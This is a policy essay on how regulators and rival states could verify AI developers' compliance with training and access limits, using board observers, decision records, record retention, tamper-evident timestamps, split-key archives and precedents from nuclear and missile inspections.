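Privilege, which lets a company keep confidential conversations with its lawyers from courts and investigators, is harder to deal with because it can lapse if an outsider listens in, even one who has promised secrecy. Observers therefore usually leave when the lawyers speak. Management could exploit this by having a lawyer present every awkward safety report. But the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that privilege protects what people tell their lawyers, not the underlying facts. The developer can therefore present the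 facts with the observer in the room and take legal advice on them afterwards. The minutes should record when the observer left, for how long and why.

Observers also avoid most of the liability that directors face. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), investors sued two observers over misleading documents for a share offering. A federal appeals court held that the observers weren't liable as directors would have been, because they couldn't vote, their loyalty was to the firm selling the shares, and shareholders couldn't vote them out.

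Board observers have an advantage over directors for verification because they can serve a regulator or the public, while directors have to put the company first. But an observer who keeps quiet about a breach may face no penalty unless a law or contract requires them to speak.

### What board records can prove

Suppose the hypothetical developer finishes a new model and its 14-day wait begins. On the morning of day two, the head of safety warns the safety committee in writing that 12 capabilities researchers can still use the model. The committee meets that afternoon, and the chief executive decides to let them keep access until day five. On day three, one of the researchers uses the model to improve a training method.

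The job logs can show the breach. The paper shows that the leaders knew of the risk, and its timestamp shows when. The minutes show that the chief executive overrode the warning. A regulator could use these records to tell a deliberate breach from an engineer's mistake, and that distinction might determine the penalty.

Board records can't show what ran on the chips. If the chief executive had ordered staff to remove the access and nobody had done it, the minutes would make it look as if the company had complied. Directors mostly know what management tells them, so if a briefing is false, even accurate minutes of it will contain false information.

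Gaps in board minutes can also be evidence. In 2015, contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell was linked to three deaths. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit against the company's directors go ahead, partly because the minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety, even though managers had received reports of contamination.

Board minutes omit some of the best evidence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face incident and that the company ignored them. The newspaper had seen emails in which executives called for faster model testing. Emails can show when a warning was sent and who received it, but a verifier would still need the board papers to find out whether the directors heard about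 it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, for a company that some reports call xAI and others SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four steps that the accord asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

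1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

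The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). The text states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump was also considering a separate ten-person board to police AI safety.

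The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, at a meeting that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying "adds heft to the agreement". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
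|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team inside the company to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | *Aim* to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

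The commitments are still voluntary, and the board commitment is the weakest because it is only an aim, so a company can miss the date without breaking it. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on 31 December would have at most a month before the committee met, so the first meetings may rely mainly on management's own account.

A committee cannot be fully independent of someone who can replace its members. Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the votes at Meta. Each company could make its commitment easier to check by publishing who sits on the committee, when it met, whether the auditor spoke to it without management present, and how many problems remain open.

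### OpenAI's two kinds of observer

OpenAI has tried two very different kinds of board observer. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did, and OpenAI then gave it a non-voting observer seat. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that the new board had made good progress and that the role was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in Europe and the United States were examining the partnership at the time.

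Microsoft's observer seat on OpenAI's board protected Microsoft, as an investor, from surprises. Microsoft had no public duty to report on safety, could give up the seat at any time, and published no account of what its observer saw. A verifier can therefore learn almost nothing from the arrangement about OpenAI's conduct while Microsoft held the seat.

The second observer, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings and can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept control of the company, which became a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments about the committee. Kolter would sit on the foundation's board but not the company's.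 California's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI gave the committee's chair "full observation rights" to attend the company's board meetings and access to the information that board receives about AI safety.

This is a better design than Microsoft's, because the person who hears the company's plans leads a committee that can stop a release. The two boards otherwise had almost the same members, so the chair's separate position matters. But outsiders can't tell how the committee uses its power. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or delayed a release, he declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

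### Security directors at foreign-owned companies

The US government has long placed people it trusts on the boards of companies with foreign owners. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases that might threaten national security. It can approve a purchase on condition that the company signs a national security agreement.

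When the Japanese company SoftBank bought control of the American phone company Sprint in 2013, their agreement required an independent security director on Sprint's board. The US government had to approve the director, who would oversee compliance and be the government's contact on security matters. Sprint appointed Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had been the country's most senior military officer. Some agreements also require an outside monitor, whom the company pays and the government approves.

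Foreign-owned defence contractors with access to classified information face stricter rules. They may have to appoint outside directors with no previous ties to the company or its owner. These directors serve on a permanent security committee of the board, and the committee's chair sends the government an annual compliance report that includes any breaches.

A security director, unlike an observer, can vote and has a director's duties. These agreements also carry penalties, which the White House accord does not. In 2024 CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and failing to report some of the incidents promptly. The Treasury also disclosed an $8.5 million penalty in a case where a company's majority shareholders had arranged the removal of all its independent directors, leaving the security director's seat empty and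 the board's security committee defunct. An AI developer with a controlling shareholder could lose its safety committee the same way, so its agreement should forbid removing members without the regulator's consent.

### When management decides elsewhere

An observer who attends every committee meeting may still miss a decision made outside the committee. Suppose the chief executive of the invented developer skips the committee this time. On the evening of day two, the chief executive and three senior researchers agree by phone to let a capabilities team try the new model, and to call it a safety test. On day ten, the committee receives a slide stating that the 14-day wait is on schedule. The observer reads every paper, attends the whole meeting and signs off accurate minutes. These records prove only that somebody told the committee the wait was on schedule.

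Boards can miss important decisions without any plot. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI had presented the launch as a research preview, and its managers may not have thought that it needed the board's attention. A written list of decisions that only the committee can make would remove that excuse. For the invented developer, the list might include:

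- allowing any capabilities team to use a new model during the 14 days
- overriding a written objection from the head of safety
- changing how the company classifies capabilities research
- ending an evaluator's access or refusing it important evidence

The developer can then connect this list to its access system and job database. The access system would block a capabilities team from opening a new model without the number of a committee decision, and the job database would store that number. An embedded evaluator could look for jobs that have no number or whose number matches no decision. In the phone-call case, the researchers would have to bypass the system or enter a false purpose, and either would leave evidence. The developer controls the system, though, so someone outside management should hold a copy of its logs.

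Before each committee meeting, the chief executive and the head of research should also sign a statement that nobody has made an exception since the previous meeting. The slide about the schedule might have been a subordinate's mistake, but a false signed statement would be much harder to explain.

National security agreements also cover contacts outside the boardroom. The government's standard agreement with a foreign-owned defence contractor can require the company to get approval for visits to or from its owner, keep records of them, and have a plan for monitoring electronic communications between the two. Applying this to all of a developer's staff would be impractical because they talk to each other all day. But a developer could require the few people who can authorise an exception to do so only in writing, on a company system that doesn't delete messages automatically.

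Four people who speak in person, write nothing down and disguise the job may still go undetected for a while. An evaluator who asks where the test results went, or an employee who knows how to reach the committee privately, is more likely than the observer to catch them.

### Minutes, decision records and a duty to report

Minutes are often brief because companies expect opposing lawyers to read them. "The committee discussed safety" tells a verifier nothing. A short decision record, completed the same day, would be more useful and needn't reveal how a model works. In the case of the 12 researchers, it might contain:

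| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Leave 12 researchers' access to the new model in place until day five |
| Made by | Chief executive, day two, 16:10 |
| Rule affected | 14-day wait |
| Warning | Paper from the head of safety, received day two, 09:20 |
| Reason for overriding it | Removing access would interrupt other work |
| Dissent | One committee member, with reasons attached |
| Evidence seen | Access list, but no job logs |
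| Next check | Committee to review the job logs on day four |

The entry for evidence seen shows whether the committee checked the claim or took someone's word for it. The developer should make a timestamped commitment to each paper when it goes out and to the draft minutes within two days. The verifier can then compare later versions with the draft to see whether the warning was softened.

The observer needs a duty to report as well as a right to attend. In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents of rogue behaviour, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But a company may override a warning without causing an incident, so the observer's contract should list the decisions to report, such as any exception to a safety rule, and set a deadline, perhaps 72 hours, for reporting them to a named regulator. The developer would have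 to waive confidentiality for these reports and protect the observer from lawsuits on the same terms as an evaluator.

The observer should send the regulator a signed statement every quarter, even when there is nothing to report. It should list the meetings they attended, the sessions they had to leave and the papers they asked for but never received. If the statement doesn't arrive, the regulator has a reason to follow up.

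## Which records to keep, and for how long

An observer's warning may lead to an investigation years later, after the developer has deleted the records that would explain what happened. Retention means keeping a record readable and unaltered until a set date. It differs from logging, which only creates the record, and from backup, which copies a system's current contents so that the company can recover them after a fire or disk failure. New backups usually overwrite old ones. If a manager edits a job entry on Monday, Tuesday's backup will contain the edited version, and within a few weeks no copy of the original may remain. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the records rule for American stockbrokers requires a backup copy, or something equally reliable, in addition to the preserved records.

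### Records for each of the three rules

The invented developer limits the size of its training runs, keeps capabilities research to 20% of compute, and waits 14 days before using a new model for that research. A later verifier would want these records (the periods are suggestions):

| Record | Rules it helps check | What the verifier does with it | Keep for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job logs | All three | Adds up chip-hours, joins the parts of a split run, finds which model each job used | 10 years |
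| Checkpoints and random seeds | Run size | Repeats parts of the run | Model's life plus 5 years, thinned out |
| Code and settings | Run size, 20% limit | Repeats the run, and sees what a job was really for | Model's life plus 5 years, and at least 10 |
| Data manifests (lists of training files with their hashes and order) | Run size, 20% limit | Repeats the run, and traces customer traffic that fed training | Model's life plus 5 years, and at least 10 |
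| Evaluation results | 14-day wait | Sees what testers learned from the new model and who received it | 10 years |
| Access logs | 14-day wait | Lists everyone who could use the new model | 10 years |
| Approvals | All three | Finds who allowed an exception or reclassified a job | 10 years |
| Incident reports | All three | Looks for leads, such as a day when logging failed | 10 years |
| Transcripts | 20% limit, 14-day wait | Reads what a model was asked to do | Internal use 5 years, customers 90 days and then a small sample |

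Ten years matches the longest retention period in current European rules. Training records need a different period because a later model may start from an earlier one's weights, in which case the earlier training run counts towards the later model's total. The "model's life" should therefore last until the developer has retired every model built from it.

Most of these records are small. If the developer ran a million jobs a day and logged a kilobyte for each, a year of entries would fit on one hard disk. Training data of 20 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, would take up 80 terabytes, and checkpoints are much bigger.

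### Storing the checkpoints

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints take up 2 petabytes. Amazon's list prices in 2025 were about $21 per terabyte per month for storage that returns a file immediately, and about $1 for its slowest archive, which can take up to two days to return one. At those rates, 2 petabytes would cost $504,000 a year in fast storage or $24,000 in the archive. Keeping only every tenth checkpoint would cut the archive bill to $2,400 a year.

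A verifier who wants to repeat part of a training run needs the optimiser state as well as the weights. With common training methods, a full checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. Saving a checkpoint for each of 10,000 segments would take 140 petabytes.

The table compares this with two sparser schedules. Its last column gives the compute needed for a 95% chance of catching a developer that faked 1% of the run:

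| What the developer keeps | Storage | Archive cost per year | Compute for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 segments | 140 petabytes | $1.7 million | 3% of the run |
| 1,000 longer segments | 14 petabytes | $170,000 | 26% of the run |
| 300 of the 10,000 segments, drawn at random | 8.4 petabytes | $100,000 | 3% of the run |

Over five years, the second schedule saves about $7.6 million in storage compared with the first. If a chip-hour costs $2, it also adds about $32 million to the cost of a check, so on average it costs more than it saves if the chance of a check is more than about one in four.

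The third schedule keeps both burdens small. The developer commits to every checkpoint during the run, and a random number from outside the company then determines which 300 segments the verifier will repeat. The developer keeps the checkpoints at both ends of each segment and deletes the rest. It knows which segments will be repeated but can no longer change them. Drawing segments daily would avoid having to store all 140 petabytes at once.

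The drawback is that if a verifier had a tip about a particular afternoon, the checkpoints from that afternoon would probably be gone. The verifier also couldn't search the whole run for sudden jumps in the weights. Keeping the weights alone from every hundredth checkpoint would allow a rough search for $2,400 a year.

### What the law requires

Current law requires much less than this. *California SB 53* (2025) lets a developer redact a safety document that it has to publish, but the developer must then keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have the same rule, and SB 315 adds a longer period for audit reports.

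The European Union asks for more. Since August 2025, *Article 53* of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. A voluntary code sets most of the retention periods. Developers that sign it agree to keep old versions of this documentation until ten years after a model's release (*General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, 2025). The code's safety chapter (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers the riskiest models.

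| | Publish or report | Keep | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework, a report with each new model, quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, serious incidents within 15 days | Unredacted versions of redacted documents, 5 years | No audit |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | The same | No audit |
| Illinois | Much the same, with incidents within 72 hours and the framework from 2028 | The same, plus the unredacted audit report while a frontier model is deployed and for 5 years after | Annual audit from 2028 |
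| EU Act and code | Model documentation for the AI Office on request, serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Model documentation and descriptions of tests and safeguards, 10 years; incident records, at least 5 | Outside tests of the riskiest models, with exceptions |

Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft federal bill would require audits nationwide, conducted by government-licensed auditors.

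All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer, so the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model may not apply to them. The retention rule also has weak enforcement provisions. Neither New York nor Illinois includes failing to keep a record among the offences that carry fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences.

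### What these laws leave out

None of these provisions requires a developer to keep its job logs, checkpoints, training code, random seeds, access logs or staff messages. They mostly require developers to keep descriptions. Annex XI of the EU AI Act, for example, requires the amount of compute used in training, the training time and the origin of the data. A verifier would have no records to check the compute total against.

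The European retention periods also start when a model goes on the market. The hypothetical developer's 14-day wait may end before then, and the periods might never start for a model the company uses only internally. Signatories agree to keep track of "key decisions" in managing risk, but the code doesn't specify how long to keep those records.

High-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, face separate rules from December 2027 at the earliest. The EU AI Act's *Article 18* will require their providers to keep documentation for ten years, but *Article 19* sets a minimum of only six months for automatically generated logs. A verifier who arrives in the second year might therefore find full documentation of a system but no logs of what it did.

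*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues (2026), describes California's approach as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while giving government the power to verify it. This division of labour is sensible, but the law lets companies delete the evidence it depends on.

New York's Act originally required developers to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the safety assessments, according to PYMNTS, citing the law firm Jones Walker, but the amended Act dropped this duty. The state may still be able to restore something similar, since its financial services department has broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models since August 2026, according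 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but it can't obtain anything the developer has already deleted.

### Stockbrokers' records

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is much stricter with brokers. Its Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep some records for six years and others, including business messages, for three. For decades, brokers had to store electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) lets them instead use a system that records every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it, so that the firm can recreate the original.

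A senior executive or an outside company must also promise in writing to give regulators access to the records. An AI developer could copy this directly, which would help if the only engineer who understands the archive has left.

The European code, by contrast, asks signatories to protect their documentation from "unintended alterations". A verifier worries more about intended ones.

Under Rule 17a-4, the record of changes covers only final versions, so a broker needn't preserve each update to its daily list of trades, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). The same rule would leave a gap in an AI developer's records, where an earlier draft may be the best evidence. If a job was labeled "capabilities" at the start of the day and "safety" at the end, the final entry wouldn't show the change.

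Strict record-keeping rules also didn't stop brokers from discussing business on channels their firms didn't record. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million after admitting that employees, including supervisors responsible for enforcing the rules, had discussed business on WhatsApp, in text messages and in personal email. The firm had often failed to search personal phones when answering subpoenas. By late 2024 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms over such messages and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties.

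An AI developer faces the same temptation to use apps that delete messages. A message that passes on the new model's advice might be the only evidence that somebody broke the 14-day rule, and an app could delete it after an hour. Banning such apps achieves little unless managers follow the ban and somebody occasionally checks. The developer should ask researchers to certify every quarter that they have kept work on company systems, and to move any work conversations they had elsewhere into the archive.

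### Arthur Andersen's retention policy

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, already had a retention policy that required staff to keep only the papers that supported an audit's conclusions and destroy the rest, unless litigation was threatened. In October 2001, as the SEC began to look into Enron, one of the firm's lawyers emailed colleagues to remind them of the policy. Staff then shredded documents and deleted files on a large scale until a subpoena arrived in November.

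A jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstruction in 2002. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had not told jurors that they could convict only if the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all of its staff.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made it a crime to destroy or falsify records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that hasn't begun. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The act also required auditors of listed companies to keep their working papers for five years, which the SEC extended to seven.

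Illinois has taken almost the opposite approach for AI. Its Act lets a developer forbid the auditor from taking notes or from copying or keeping material. The state receives the audit report with the developer's redactions and has no explicit right to the full version. The Act does require "generally accepted auditing standards", which in finance normally include keeping working papers. A developer and its auditor could therefore reasonably agree to seal the papers on the developer's premises.

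Andersen's case also shows why a developer should set a deletion schedule before any dispute. Software should carry out the schedule automatically and log every deletion, so that the log will show if the company deletes files early. When anyone at the company expects an investigation, a legal hold should suspend deletion of the relevant records, and only an outside lawyer should be able to lift it.

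### Proofs that age

The proof of a record's date can become unreliable even if the record itself survives for ten years. Most timestamps rely on a digital signature. If somebody discovers in 2031 how to forge that kind of signature, they can create a convincing timestamp for March 2027, and a verifier can no longer tell genuine timestamps from forged ones.

The developer can solve this by renewing the timestamp while the old one is still sound. The developer sends the old timestamp to a service that uses a stronger signature, which signs it together with the current date. The new signature proves that the old one existed before anyone could forge it. One renewal can cover the whole archive, because a single root of the hash tree covers every record. *Evidence Record Syntax*, an internet standard from 2007, sets out the procedure.

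A failing hash function would take more work to fix. The developer would have to reread every file and hash it with a new function before the old one broke, which is another reason to keep fewer checkpoints. Publishing a root widely gives some protection against broken signatures, because altering every copy is hard. The timestamping company Surety, for example, began printing its hashes in The New York Times in 1995.

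Renewing the signatures on stored records has become more urgent. The Record (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that unpublished discoveries about current cryptography had led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Because the details are secret, outsiders can't work out which signatures to distrust first. A large enough quantum computer would also break the signatures that most systems use today.

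Quantum-resistant signatures are the obvious replacement, but some of them may fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate that had survived two years of expert review. The developer should therefore sign with two unrelated methods, so that a forger would have to break both. Two suitable American standards are ML-DSA, which relies on a lattice problem, and SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. It would be sensible to renew existing timestamps this way now, and again whenever experts lose confidence in either method.

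### Reasons to delete

Customers tell AI models about their health, money and marriages, and European law forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it. Privacy is therefore a strong reason to delete customer transcripts early, but a weaker one for the 14-day rule, because most of the evidence concerns the developer's own staff and agents. If the developer erases a transcript's text and salt but keeps its hash, every other entry in the log still passes its check.

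**Zero-retention contracts.** If a contract forbids the developer from keeping a customer's text, the job database records only the amount of text. Where the contract allows it, the developer could also keep a salted hash of the text and give the salt to the customer, who could later prove what the text was. But a customer that is secretly doing research for the developer would have no reason to cooperate.

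An archive of late checkpoints gives thieves more to steal, because each one is nearly a finished model. The European code calls for signatories to encrypt stored weights and keep a register of every place that holds a copy. The register would also help a verifier check where a new model was during its 14 days.

In a lawsuit, opposing lawyers can demand whatever records a company keeps. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The order lasted until September and exempted customers with zero-retention agreements. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. After this case, a company lawyer might well advise keeping as few records as possible.

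The last objection is the hardest to answer, because a developer could lose a lawsuit over records that a less careful developer would never have kept. Legislators could reduce this risk by limiting how safety archives can be obtained and used in unrelated lawsuits, while leaving regulators free to read them. American law already places similar limits on cockpit voice recordings in lawsuits over plane crashes.

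### Sealed archives and split keys

Until then, a developer can seal its archive by encrypting the records and giving up sole control of the key. A method called secret sharing divides the key among several people. Suppose the key is the number 42. The developer picks a random slope, say 17, and draws the line *y* = 42 + 17*x*, which passes through the points (1, 59), (2, 76) and (3, 93). It gives one point to each of three custodians and destroys the key. Any two can redraw the line and read off 42 where *x* is zero. A custodian with one point can't, because a line through that point could start anywhere. (Real systems use remainders, as the toy hash did, so that one share reveals nothing at all.)

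The three custodians might be the developer, its evaluator and a trustee that both accept. The developer then couldn't open the archive alone to see what evidence an investigator might find, and it couldn't block an investigation by withholding its share. A thief would need two shares as well as the files.

Sealing has limits:

- A court can order the custodians to open the archive, so encryption gives no protection from lawsuits.
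- Any two custodians can collude. A trustee that depends on the developer's business would be a poor choice.
- If two custodians lose their shares, nobody can ever read the records. Splitting the key into five shares and requiring three would allow for two losses and make collusion harder.
- The developer still has the original files until it deletes them, and outsiders may not be able to confirm that it has.
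- A custodian or the developer may go bankrupt. Article 18 tells EU countries to plan for this with high-risk systems, and a private agreement should name a successor and pay for storage in advance.

The developer could seal files full of random noise, and nobody would notice until an investigation. Once a year, the evaluator and the trustee should open a few files at random, compare them with the original commitments, and try to repeat one training segment. Repeating the segment would also show whether the developer still has the necessary software and chips, which becomes less likely as the archive ages.

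## Evidence that a rival state could accept

An archive whose key is split among three custodians might satisfy a court in the developer's own country. A rival government would ask where the custodians live. If all three are in the developer's country, its government might be able to order them to take part in a deception and forbid them to talk about it.

### Why domestic proof may not convince a rival

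A domestic regulator can check a developer's chip inventory against manufacturers' invoices, electricity bills and cloud companies' records. This works because a dishonest developer would have to corrupt each source separately. A government that secretly supports the developer may be able to have all of these records falsified, so a rival state may treat them as a single source. The rival will want some evidence that this government can't control, such as its own satellite pictures or a foreign manufacturer's sales records.

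A regulator wants to know whether one developer kept to its limit, but a rival also wants to know whether anyone else in the country exceeded it, including the army and the intelligence agencies. Even if the invented developer proved everything about its 100,000 chips, the rival would still have to wonder about a government laboratory with 20,000 more.

Attestation also requires trusting the chip maker. Chinese officials have questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and American officials would be no more willing to rely on a report signed by a Chinese chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any verification system built into chips.

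Inspections can also expose secrets. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for its own spying. An AI inspector would face more temptation, since the code and weights that prove compliance are also what a rival would most like to copy. In their 2025 report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

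Timing also matters more to a rival state than to a regulator. A regulator that discovers a breach after two years can still fine the company, but a rival's main remedy is to stop complying too, and by then it may be two years behind. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) therefore want warnings to arrive before the violator gains any meaningful advantage.

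Weapons inspectors have met most of these problems. In three of their cases, a country had to prove what it had done years earlier.

### South Africa's uranium accounts

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That autumn it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear material. The agency's member states asked it to check whether the list was complete, which meant working out how much bomb-grade uranium the country had ever made. President F. W. de Klerk didn't admit to the bombs until March 1993.

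The inspectors relied on the fact that an enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the form of uranium that bombs need, so the amount going in must equal the amount coming out. Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235. The plant separates it into a small amount of product with a much higher percentage and a large amount of waste with a lower one.

Suppose a plant has used 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contain 711 kilograms of uranium-235, and its owner declares 300 kilograms of product enriched to 90%. The product contains 270 kilograms of uranium-235, so the other 441 should be in the waste, making it about 0.44% uranium-235 by weight. If inspectors measure only 0.35%, about 92 kilograms are missing. The IAEA assumes that 25 kilograms could be enough for a bomb, so the owner may have hidden enough for three bombs.

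If the measurement of the waste is wrong by 0.025 percentage points, this calculation will be off by a bomb's worth of uranium-235.

The IAEA's early calculations for South Africa left an apparent discrepancy. South Africa let inspectors into closed facilities and gave them the pilot enrichment plant's historical operating records. The inspectors used the records to reconstruct the plant's production. In a September 1993 report to its General Conference, the agency concluded that, given the usual uncertainties in such data, the plant's output was consistent with the uranium fed into it.

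South Africa had destroyed most of its bomb designs and technical documents by then, but the check succeeded because the country had kept its records of the material. An AI developer could similarly keep its method secret and still prove a total if it had saved the daily figures behind that total.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. In May, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of plutonium, waste and dust from the equipment and sent them to laboratories.

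The laboratories could date the work because one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, turns into americium at a known rate, half of it in about 14 years. Separating plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. If about 5% of the plutonium-241 has changed, the separation happened roughly a year ago, and about 14% means roughly three years. The results pointed to operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. According to the IAEA's fact sheet on North Korea, the waste also didn't match the declared plutonium. The analysis suggested the country had undeclared plutonium, but the agency couldn't tell whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

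In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it believed held more waste. It had American satellite photographs suggesting that North Korea had tried to hide one of them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its agreement, although the agency had not seen inside the sites. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation. Otherwise a party that was cheating would do better to refuse inspections than to let inspectors find the evidence.

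The remaining way to learn the truth was to measure selected fuel rods from the reactor, which could have shown whether the core was the original one or a replacement. In May and June 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 rods in a way that made it impossible to tell where in the reactor each had been. The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the agency could no longer establish whether North Korea had diverted material. The rods still existed without a record of their positions, much as an AI developer might keep its checkpoints but lose the order in which it used the training data.

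### Iraq's missing proof

After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and longer-range missile programmes and let inspectors supervise the destruction of the weapons. Iraq handed over some of the weapons, but that summer it secretly destroyed many of the others, along with many of the records. In March 1992 it admitted part of this. Because no inspectors had witnessed the destruction, Iraq from then on had to prove that it had happened.

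The inspectors largely confirmed Iraq's account of its missiles. They knew from the supplier, the Soviet Union, that Iraq had imported 819 Scud missiles. They dug up and examined the wreckage of those that Iraq claimed to have destroyed on its own. In January 1999 the UN Special Commission, which ran the inspections, reported that it had accounted for 817 of the 819.

Anthrax was much harder to verify because Iraq had made it domestically. Iraq said it had produced about 8,500 litres and destroyed all of it in 1991. On 27 January 2003 Blix, by then head of the UN's new inspection body, told the Security Council that there was "no convincing evidence for its destruction". He added that Iraq had left about 650 kilograms of imported growth medium out of its latest declaration, enough to produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Iraq offered to measure traces in the soil where it had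 poured the anthrax away. Blix replied in March that the results would still be open to interpretation.

The United States and its allies invaded later that month, partly because they believed Iraq still had these weapons. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that it had found no such stockpiles and that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had lied so often that few governments would take its word, and it had discarded the evidence that it had destroyed those weapons.

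### Inspectors at the missile factory gate

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in force from June 1988, American and Soviet inspectors lived beside each other's missile factories. The treaty banned a class of ground-launched missiles. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked almost the same from outside. A satellite couldn't tell which of the two was inside a sealed canister.

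The treaty let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the factory's gate around the clock for up to 13 years. The Soviet Union had the same right at a rocket plant in Magna, Utah. At Votkinsk the inspectors measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and X-rayed the second stage to check its size, which differed between the two missiles. They could also look inside a canister up to eight times a year. They had no general right to walk around the factory, so its production methods stayed secret.

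Even this narrow arrangement caused quarrels. In March 1990, during a dispute over how to operate the X-ray machine, Soviet officials sent several missiles out without letting the Americans scan them. The two sides then negotiated a procedure, and the monitoring continued until the 13-year term ended in 2001.

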